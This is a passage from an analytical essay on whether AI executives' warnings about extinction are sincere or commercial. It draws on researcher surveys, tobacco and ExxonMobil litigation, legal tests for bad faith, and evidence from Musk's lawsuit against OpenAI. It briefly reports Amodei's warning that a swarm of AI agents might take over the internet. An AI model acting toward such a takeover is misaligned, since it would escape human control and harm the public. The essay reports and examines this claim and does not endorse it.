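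Other parts of the proposal fit the charge better. Amodei would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. That could be impossible for a rival that gives its weights away. Anthropic also already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. But a company that sincerely thought a precaution necessary would also adopt it first and then ask the law to impose it on everyone. A better test would be a rule that reduced the danger and helped Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic opposed that rule without a good reason, this would support the capture charge much more than its backing of rules it already follows.

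### Before there was anything to sell

Alexander's best evidence for Amodei's sincerity is a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013 between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei, a biologist by training, didn't join the AI field until the following year. He can't have been promoting a company that he would help to found eight years later.

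Amodei's later statements are weaker evidence of sincerity, because by then he worked for OpenAI. In a 2017 podcast he said that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that organisations building AI could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the leading labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Alexander takes this from a *New Yorker* article, in which Hedley recalls Greg Brockman repeatedly asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Hedley's proposal resembles the one Amodei made in 2026, so Amodei seems to have wanted companies to coordinate before he had Anthropic's position to protect, though as an OpenAI employee he could also have gained from an agreement among labs.

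Early statements can show where a belief came from, but not whether the person still holds it or how he uses it now. Someone could fear AI in 2013, found a company because of that fear, and later discover that frightening speeches help the company. Alexander overstates the case when he writes that the companies' leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In 2013 Amodei was discussing superintelligence in general. In September 2026 he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet, and his statements from 2013 can't show whether he believes that.

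Amodei's view of slowing down has also changed. In the September essay he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 the models were far more capable, but Anthropic was also ahead of its competitors and had a lead that a slowdown could preserve. The timing therefore doesn't show whether he changed his view because of the more capable models or because of Anthropic's interests. A call for a slowdown while Anthropic was behind would have been stronger evidence of sincerity.

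### Resignations, a listing and a delay

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean what they said, and resigning from a highly paid job can be one. Alexander's examples include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably also gave up millions. The signal depends on the cost each expected when he decided, whether or not he eventually had to pay it.

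Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, doubts that Coxon lost so much. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), written two days after the resignation, he predicted that Coxon would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety. That would reduce his loss, but only a very well-paid job would make up for shares in a company about to be listed. A resignation also shows only what the person resigning believes. Coxon's account of his former colleagues is still useful evidence against the hype charge, because he was accusing their employers of recklessness and had no obvious reason to flatter them. But he wanted people to take his warning seriously, and it helps him if they think insiders share his fears.

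Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving AI. Zeteo asked sarcastically whether he and his colleagues would do so when the listing brought in billions. Nobody had offered Thomas that trade, so keeping his shares doesn't show that he lied. But he gave up nothing by saying he would accept it, so the statement adds little to his earlier one that he was afraid.

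The listing counts against the view that Anthropic gives up money for safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf writes that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but takes "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Amodei argues that other companies and authoritarian states would build AI anyway, and that a careful company has most influence when it leads the industry, which requires a great deal of money. This argument is convenient for him, because it implies that the best thing he can do for humanity also makes him richer. That is a reason to suspect motivated reasoning, but a much weaker reason to think that he doesn't believe the argument.

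Safety advocates who attack Anthropic mostly accuse it of acting against its own beliefs. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are truly worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical, because its example "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The protesters and the Center for AI Safety's coalition also wanted the company to take the danger more seriously. Their hostility is evidence against the view that the safety movement exists to promote Anthropic, but it also reflects badly on the company, because people who know the arguments for its strategy well have concluded that its conduct doesn't match its warnings.

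Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". The company had held back some models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another. Outsiders can't easily tell how much money this cost. Some of the precautions are also weaker than those Amodei wants the law to require. Nolan reports that he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic would try out 14 days. A company that fears losing its lead to less careful rivals might sincerely propose a rule that it wouldn't follow alone, but a company that only wanted to look responsible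 might propose the same rule.

An act that pays is a poor costly signal because people who don't mean it have the same reason to do it. If a shop recalls a faulty kettle and loses a year's profit, it probably cares about its customers' safety. If the recall brings so much good publicity that sales rise, a shop that cared only about money would have recalled the kettle too. The same is true of a six-week delay. If 60 per cent of sincere companies would accept a delay that investors reward, and so would 50 per cent of insincere ones, the news should lower a 20 per cent suspicion only to 17 per cent. If the delay were so expensive that just 10 per cent of insincere companies would accept it, the suspicion should fall to 4 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

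In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so other companies copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If this works, precautions become profitable, and even companies that don't care about safety will take them. That would be good for the public, but it would make Anthropic's precautions weak evidence of its motives.

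None of this makes the 7 per cent rise evidence that the delay was a trick. A share price reflects what buyers expect, and Amodei had to decide before he knew how they would react. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which some buyers may have taken as a sign of a very powerful model. Others may have thought that better security made an expensive accident less likely. Even if the delay caused the whole rise and Amodei foresaw it, he could have had another reason for acting, just as a surgeon who knows she will earn a fee may operate because the patient needs it. A fall of 7 per cent wouldn't have proved him sincere either, since he might have expected a rise. A message in which he recommended the delay because investors would like it would be far better evidence than the price.

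### Researchers who don't run AI companies

Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried about AI as the people who sell it. If only the sellers were worried, their financial interest would be an obvious explanation. He cites Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Two famous scientists could be exceptions, so surveys of the whole field are better evidence.

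Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023. The survey asked some participants how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or to disempower it in a comparably severe and lasting way. Others got a version of the question about losing control of AI, or one limited to the next hundred years. All participants also assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task.

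| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The typical researcher therefore thought the chance of a catastrophe was low but far from negligible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer to the first question was 16.2 per cent, much higher than the median, because some researchers gave very high figures. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, from 2024. Alexander reports that over half of the participants in that survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction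 or severe disempowerment, and that 72 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer the 2023 survey, which reached 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 15 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk* shows how much self-selection can matter. When its authors asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a similar question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. If researchers who saw at least a 10 per cent risk were three times as likely as the others to take part in the survey, the 47 per cent in the table would correspond to only about 23 per cent of the field.

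Grace's research group, AI Impacts, tried to prevent this. Its *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. The most useful check was that participants who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5 per cent. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a special fear of extinction. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, so it isn't a neutral pollster, but it has described its methods in enough detail for critics to check them.

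Researchers could still be repeating what AI companies tell them, so their agreement might not be independent. But Grace and colleagues found the same 5 per cent median for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, years before Anthropic existed or ChatGPT made AI companies famous, which makes this less likely. AI researchers have some stake of their own, since their field gets more attention if people think it could change the world. But most would gain nothing from a law that favored Anthropic, and some could lose from one that slowed their research.

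*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent of whom named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. This seems to contradict the results above, but both findings can be true, because a researcher can see a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and worry more about misinformation, which she thinks is almost certain. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent thought that AI's spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts criticises O'Donovan and colleagues' survey for its 4 per cent response rate, though AI Impacts organises a competing survey and so has an interest in the comparison.

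The surveys show that people can come to fear extinction without a company to promote, which weakens all three versions of the commercial charge. But the surveys don't support the most extreme warnings. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, and the typical researcher's estimate is much closer to the sceptics' than to Kokotajlo's. Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" is also hard to test with these figures, because nobody put the same questions to a representative sample of the big companies' staff.

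### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A company might hope that stories about extinction would make people forget AI's current harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this works in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present dangers such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various harms.

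The extinction stories strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference suggested distraction, but it just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect.

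Reading five items once is very different from reading headlines for years. Distraction could also happen in places that the experiments didn't cover, such as a newsroom with one technology reporter or a Senate committee with time for one hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human traits in AI, similarly says that the result counts against a simple theory about individuals but leaves open how institutions divide their attention and money. To show that distraction happens in institutions, someone could compare how much time legislators spent on present harms before and after extinction became a popular subject.

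Even a clear effect wouldn't prove that anyone intended it, and the lack of one doesn't prove the companies innocent, since an executive could try to distract the public and fail. But the experiments take away the easiest argument for the charge, that distraction obviously works and so somebody must be using it.

### The same tests for accelerationists

Independent agreement also helps accelerationists, who are accused of denying the danger for money. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39 per cent chose a faster speed than the current one and 35 per cent chose a slower one. Fifty-five per cent attributed other people's fears of AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.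 The sceptical superforecasters of 2023 had no AI companies to protect either. An investor who says the danger is exaggerated is therefore saying something many people believe without being paid to.

Independent support for his policies is weaker. In the same survey, 70 per cent of researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Opinion about the speed of AI development may have changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

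Many accelerationists have invested in technology for most of their careers, so it is difficult to check what they believed before they had a stake. Andreessen argued in 2011, long before the current AI boom, that software companies would take over much of the economy. But he had co-founded a16z two years earlier and already owned shares in such companies. He didn't invent his optimism about technology for AI, but the record can't show whether it was independent of his financial interest. The test is therefore uninformative in his case, and it would be unfair to say he failed it.

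Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is a clearer case. Alexander mentions in brackets that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which invites readers to connect the two. But LeCun took the same position in the Munk Debate of 2023, before he had that company. He worked for Meta then, so he already had an interest in the question, but his new shares can't explain an opinion he already held. Readers who accept the 2013 discussion as evidence of Amodei's sincerity should also accept the debate as evidence of LeCun's, though it is weaker.

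Sacrifices are harder to compare. Andreessen's donation to Leading the Future could pay for itself if the network defeats rules that would hurt his investments, so it is weak evidence of sincerity for the same reason as Anthropic's delay. An investor would be more convincing if he opposed a subsidy or trade restriction that helped his own companies, on the ground that it slowed AI down. People who fear AI and work for an AI company can always show that they mean it by resigning. An investor who thinks AI will do enormous good has no such opportunity, because acting on his beliefs also serves his interests. An observer who demanded a sacrifice from both sides as proof of sincerity would mostly favor the side whose beliefs happen to call for one.

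### Sincere leaders and self-regulation

Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, but that the public still shouldn't let him decide how fast AI develops. Karpf doesn't expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and he regards many of the people who do as ideologues who have talked each other into believing it. He thinks their warnings are more than marketing, though they generate a good deal of it as a side effect. He expects the companies to abandon any promise once it becomes inconvenient, because they are racing each other.

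His remark about ideologues is a fair objection to counting the colleagues who supported Coxon as separate witnesses. If they all belong to one community and read the same essays, nine of them may provide little more evidence than one. The objection is weaker against the surveys of thousands of researchers, most of whom had no special interest in the subject.

Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. He argues that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill and earn a fifth of what its engineers earn will eventually apply for jobs there or lack the standing to challenge anyone. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001,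 and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited it. This could happen even if Amodei and every evaluator were honest.

Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked in June for compulsory testing and a government power to block releases, and the September essay calls on governments to require evaluators at other companies. In November he proposed legislation that would include outside audits. Karpf's narrower complaint, that a company that helps write even binding rules can shape them to suit itself, is harder to answer. The company may do so while sincerely believing that what suits it is also safest.

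He sometimes brings motive into his argument. On 10 September he wrote that Altman, Musk and even Amodei would say whatever served their immediate interests. A week later he wrote that Amodei had a conscience and believed his own words, but that the same couldn't be said of Altman or Musk. His case for outside control doesn't depend on either judgement. A legislator who thinks Amodei is honest and one who thinks he is a fraud can both vote to require evaluators whom the company doesn't pay and can't dismiss.

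Somebody would still have to appoint those evaluators, and Karpf doesn't trust the Trump administration to do it. He would rather slow the industry by opposing new data centers until a more competent government can regulate it. An accelerationist could accept everything he says about conflicts of interest and still reject that plan because she thinks the delay would do more harm than good.

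## Internal documents and what courts require

Outsiders who judge a company by its interests, its public statements and what it has given up are guessing at what its executives believe. Private records are better evidence, because people write things to colleagues that they wouldn't tell customers. Lawsuits have made many of these records public, and judges have had to decide how much they prove.

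### The tobacco companies

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research on cancer for his employer. He concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Eleven months later Reynolds and other tobacco companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

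Those two documents alone wouldn't prove that the companies were lying. Teague was one chemist summarising other people's work, and his superiors may have disagreed with him. Later records are much harder to explain innocently. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". A 1969 memo from the same company said "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public had heard. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, swore to a congressional committee that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

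The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler held a nine-month trial without a jury, heard 84 witnesses in person, read written testimony from 162 more and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. She ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. The government only had to prove that its charge was more likely true than false, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

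The companies argued on appeal that the judge had pieced together an intent to deceive from what different employees knew, and that no single person had both known the truth and denied it. Ben Hoffman would call this irrelevant, since he thinks an organisation can have a deceptive disposition without any individual deciding to deceive. The appeals court didn't need to rely on that view, because it thought the record was strong enough to infer that senior people responsible for the statements had known they were untrue.

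### ExxonMobil's climate projections

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared what the oil company's scientists had predicted with what happened. They found temperature projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed articles from 1977 to 2003. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government researchers at the time.

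In public, the company stressed how little anyone knew about climate change. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. Its spokesman cited a New York judge who praised the rigor of the company's staff in 2019. That judge was deciding whether ExxonMobil had misled investors about how it planned for the cost of future climate rules, and he said his ruling did not absolve the company of responsibility for climate change. So the ruling doesn't refute the findings of Supran and colleagues. The case is still a warning to accusers, because the state withdrew its fraud claims at the end of the trial and then lost even on its remaining claims, which didn't require proof of intent.

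The study proves less about belief than the tobacco papers do. Nobody could know in 1999 how accurate the projections would turn out to be, so their accuracy isn't evidence of what Raymond thought. What his scientists had told the company's managers matters more. A 1982 briefing on the greenhouse effect went to many of them, with an instruction not to distribute it outside the company. Raymond may still have distrusted models that his own staff used, but he should have told his audience that those scientists had reached much the same results as everyone else. The company didn't hide its research altogether, since five of the twelve documents were published articles. The better charge is that it told the general public something very different from what its scientists were telling other scientists.

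### How courts infer what people believed

American courts have several tests for states of mind. The best known applies when a public figure sues for defamation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the public figure has had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court explained that a speaker is reckless only if he had serious doubts about the truth, so carelessness isn't enough. A defendant can't escape liability just by swearing that he believed the story. A jury may disbelieve him if he made it up, relied entirely on an anonymous phone call, or printed something so improbable that only a reckless person would have printed it.

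Despite the name, actual malice has little to do with ill will or greed. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court said that a newspaper's wish to sell more copies or help a candidate's opponent couldn't establish actual malice by itself, though it could count alongside other evidence. The newspaper had failed to interview a key witness or listen to a tape that could have disproved its story, and the Court thought it had deliberately avoided the truth. By this standard, proving actual malice in Y Combinator's false claim that SB 1047 could jail developers for failing to foresee misuse would require evidence that someone there had seriously doubted the claim.

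To prove fraud, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false and meant the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably did so and suffered a loss. Many states require "clear and convincing" evidence of this, a higher standard than the one in the tobacco case. California, where Elon Musk sued OpenAI, is an exception. Courts don't define "clear and convincing" with a number, but when Judge Jack Weinstein asked the judges of his New York district for one in 1978, their answers ranged from 60 to 75 per cent. A threshold of 75 per cent makes sense if a false finding of fraud does three times as much harm as a missed one.

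A broken promise is fraud only if the person who made it intended at the time to break it. A company that promises to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety and later spends a tenth may have lied, run short of money or changed its mind. To show that it lied, the accuser needs evidence from when the company made the promise, and private messages are most useful for this.

Courts use another method to test for pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist. He later took part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant, and when he applied for a job there again, the company rejected him, citing the protest. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases. The worker first shows that he belongs to a racial minority, was qualified for an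 open job and was turned away while the employer kept looking. The employer must then give a lawful reason. Finally, the worker gets a fair chance to show that this reason is a pretext. The Court thought evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done comparable things would be especially relevant. Green eventually lost because the lower courts accepted the company's reason.

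Someone who gives a false reason may not be hiding the motive the accuser suspects. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved the reasons a halfway house gave for firing a black supervisor, but thought the cause could have been personal dislike rather than race. The Supreme Court held that he didn't have to find discrimination. Likewise, if an AI company says it withheld a model for safety and this turns out to be untrue, the real reason may have been a desire for publicity or a shortage of chips.

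*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's stated reason for wanting to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The records showed that he had started working towards the question soon after taking office, long before the Justice Department requested it. His staff had looked for another agency to request the question before settling on the voting rights explanation, and had then helped arrange the Justice Department's letter.

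Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". He accepted that officials may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and that Ross could lawfully have chosen to add the question. But the evidence didn't fit the only explanation Ross had given. The Court sent the matter back without deciding Ross's real reason, and the administration soon dropped the question.

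### Why judges usually avoid the subject

The census case was unusual. In *Constitutional Bad Faith* (2016), the legal scholar David Pozen points out that good faith is central to contract law and international law, but that judges hardly mention it when they decide constitutional disputes between government institutions. Politicians, meanwhile, often accuse each other of constitutional bad faith.

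Pozen says judges are reluctant to find bad faith partly because it is hard to establish. A legislature's hundreds of members may vote for the same bill for different reasons, and a judge can't easily say which reasons belong to the legislature. A finding of bad faith is also a serious insult to officials whose cooperation the courts need, and it can make a conflict worse. Judges can often avoid it by asking whether a law exceeds the government's powers or treats people unequally, regardless of what legislators wanted.

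Because of this restraint, an official can follow the letter of the rules and still defeat their purpose without a court ever saying so. But it is even harder to attribute one motive to the many members of a loose camp, such as accelerationists or safety advocates, than to the members of a legislature, who at least vote on a text.

### What people outside court can copy

Critics can borrow the courts' requirement to be specific. A legal complaint identifies a statement, who made it, when, and what makes it deceptive, much as a substantive motion in the House of Commons names a member and a charge. The accusation "OpenAI doesn't care about safety" is too vague for anyone to disprove, but the company can use dates and records to answer "When OpenAI promised this test in March, its executives had already decided to skip it."

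Critics can also ask for an explanation before they call it a pretext, and then check how the accused treats similar cases. If an investor opposes a state AI law because he says companies can't cope with fifty sets of rules, a critic can see whether he also opposes the differing state tax breaks that his companies receive. Someone who suspects a safety group of protecting Anthropic can compare its response to a secret test at Anthropic with its response to one at OpenAI. The cases have to be alike in the respects that matter. Tax breaks may be easier to manage than safety rules, and the critic should let the investor make that argument.

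Critics, unlike courts, can't force people to hand over documents. A judge can order a company to produce its messages, and lawyers can question under oath the people who wrote them. A journalist mostly gets what somebody chooses to leak. An accuser who follows every other step may therefore still fall short of the standard a court would require, and the honest response is to make a smaller claim. Compelled disclosure can also do harm, as the nonprofits that received OpenAI's subpoenas complained.

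### Greg Brockman's notes

The largest release of private papers from an AI company came from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015. Musk said he had donated $38 million on the condition that OpenAI remain an open-source nonprofit. His lawyers obtained a private journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is hundreds of pages long, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

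Musk's filing quoted Brockman's notes from November 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, which they called a "b-corp". According to the filing, Brockman "privately fretted" about concealing the founders' plans. Its main evidence for this was a passage in which he wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts from the notes beside the filing's quotations.

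Read alone, this sounds as if Brockman knows he is deceiving someone, but he may instead be refusing to make a promise he might break. The next lines support the second reading, since he goes on to draft something he could truthfully say: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape".

In another, more damaging passage, Brockman wrote that he couldn't see OpenAI becoming a for-profit without a nasty fight, and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting one. The filing omitted the sentence's last words, "just without him", but they hardly help OpenAI. Brockman was imagining a future dispute, not confessing to a particular lie, but "correctly" suggests he thought Musk would have a fair complaint. OpenAI doesn't explain the word in its commentary. It says instead that nobody ever told Musk they had accepted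 his terms, and that he and his staff knew the founders preferred a for-profit. If so, messages from the time should show it.

The filing also quotes Brockman's remark that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The remark shows what he thought was wrong in 2017 but doesn't suggest that he planned to do it. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm after Musk left, so the remark could support a charge of hypocrisy, unless Musk's departure changed the situation as much as the company says.

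Musk's lawyers also quoted Musk himself selectively. Their filing says he insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor. In the September 2017 call notes, Musk says they must work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a company. He added that the nonprofit should continue in some form, and that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". So he was willing to consider a for-profit, though this doesn't show that he would have accepted the one OpenAI later built.

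On the same call, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, suggested that the mission might be to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". This is useful evidence against the charge that AI companies invented the danger as marketing, because he was talking to colleagues about how to set up the organisation, five years before ChatGPT. It is weak evidence about OpenAI's current executives, because Sutskever has since left.

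### What selection can hide

OpenAI's extracts give readers more context than Musk's, but OpenAI is also a party to the case. It chose which pages to print, and one of its extracts has a gap in the middle. The two sides have published a small part of the journal.

A long private record will contain something damaging about almost anybody. Suppose that a sincere person writes a sentence that looks damning by itself on one page in a hundred, and an insincere person does so on one page in twenty. If someone opened each journal at a single random page and found such a sentence, the likelihood ratio would be 5. But a lawyer who searches 300 pages has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in the sincere person's journal (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and is practically certain to find one in the other. The ratio is then about 1.05, so the discovery proves next to nothing. (The figures are invented.)

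How often people write such sentences, and exactly what they admit in them, is better evidence. In the tobacco case, the judge had thousands of documents from several companies over five decades, and the companies could add any context they thought would help. Yeaman's sentence about nicotine also needs very little context. Brockman's notes are harder to interpret because he was considering several plans and hadn't settled on any.

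### How Musk's case ended

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss Musk's fraud claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she cited Brockman's note about a lie and an email from two months earlier, in which the board member Shivon Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to "continue with the non-profit structure". Together the two documents are more suspicious than either is alone. But Zilis was passing on what she understood Brockman to want, and he could have changed his mind during two months of difficult negotiations.

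Musk's lawyer said the ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances. At that stage a judge decides only whether the evidence justifies a trial, and nobody had yet weighed that evidence against Brockman's explanation.

No jury ever decided Musk's fraud claims against OpenAI and Altman. He dropped them just before the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims in his complaint (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). Those two were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he wanted to "streamline the case for trial" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI*, 2026). His lawyers may have doubted that they could prove fraud, or they may have thought that simpler claims would persuade a jury more easily.

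After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge, who was not bound by their verdict, agreed and dismissed the claims. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026), so they didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

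Both sides still talk as though the matter were settled. The Free Press Journal reports that Musk, who plans to appeal, said there was "no question" that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that the only question was when they did it. On a page about the dispute, OpenAI attributes his lawsuits to jealousy, regret and a wish to derail a competitor. Musk owns a rival AI company and in 2025 tried to buy the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so he has an obvious conflict of interest, though he may still believe his complaint. Goldman quotes her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who had long assumed that Musk's aim was the lawsuit itself and that he would settle at the last minute. Musk went to trial, but this is only weak evidence against that theory, because someone so wealthy can afford a trial he expects to lose.

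### The memos about Sam Altman

The trial also produced evidence about OpenAI's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had written a memo for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The memo was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), Helen Toner, then a board member, testified that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court that he believed he was honest.

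The memo is good evidence of what Sutskever believed about Altman in 2023, because he wrote it privately and at some risk to his own position. It is weaker evidence of what Altman believed, because Sutskever got most of its screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said under oath that he had not checked some of her accounts with the other people involved, and that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. He also kept the memo from Altman, fearing that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. That may have been sensible, but the directors therefore read the accusations without Altman's answers. Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, but he explained that he was trying to save the company, so his signature doesn't show that he had stopped believing the memo.

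In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in *The New Yorker* that drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei made while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Tech Brew, the article alleges that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he championed in public.

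Similar complaints recorded by two senior colleagues are better evidence than complaints recorded by one, provided that neither colleague got them from the other. Both now run rival companies, but Amodei took his notes before Anthropic existed, so he can't have written them to help it. He may have had other quarrels with Altman at the time. Someone who keeps notes on a boss he distrusts is also likely to record broken promises and leave out those that were kept.

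Even if every episode happened as described, Altman may have meant a commitment when he made it and later given it low priority. To show bad faith about safety, an accuser would need something like a message from the time of the commitment in which Altman said he didn't expect to honour it. The memos support a narrower but still serious charge, that several people who worked closely with him concluded they couldn't rely on what he told them.

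Some former employees went further. Fortune (2025) quotes a court filing in support of Musk's case in which one of them wrote that OpenAI had used its mission "all along as a facade" to manipulate its workforce and the public. He had inside knowledge, but he also had a conflict of interest because he had moved to Anthropic. Brockman's journal counts against "all along", because a founder who saw the mission as a facade would have had little reason to worry in private about what would be morally bankrupt.

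### Groups whose papers are still private

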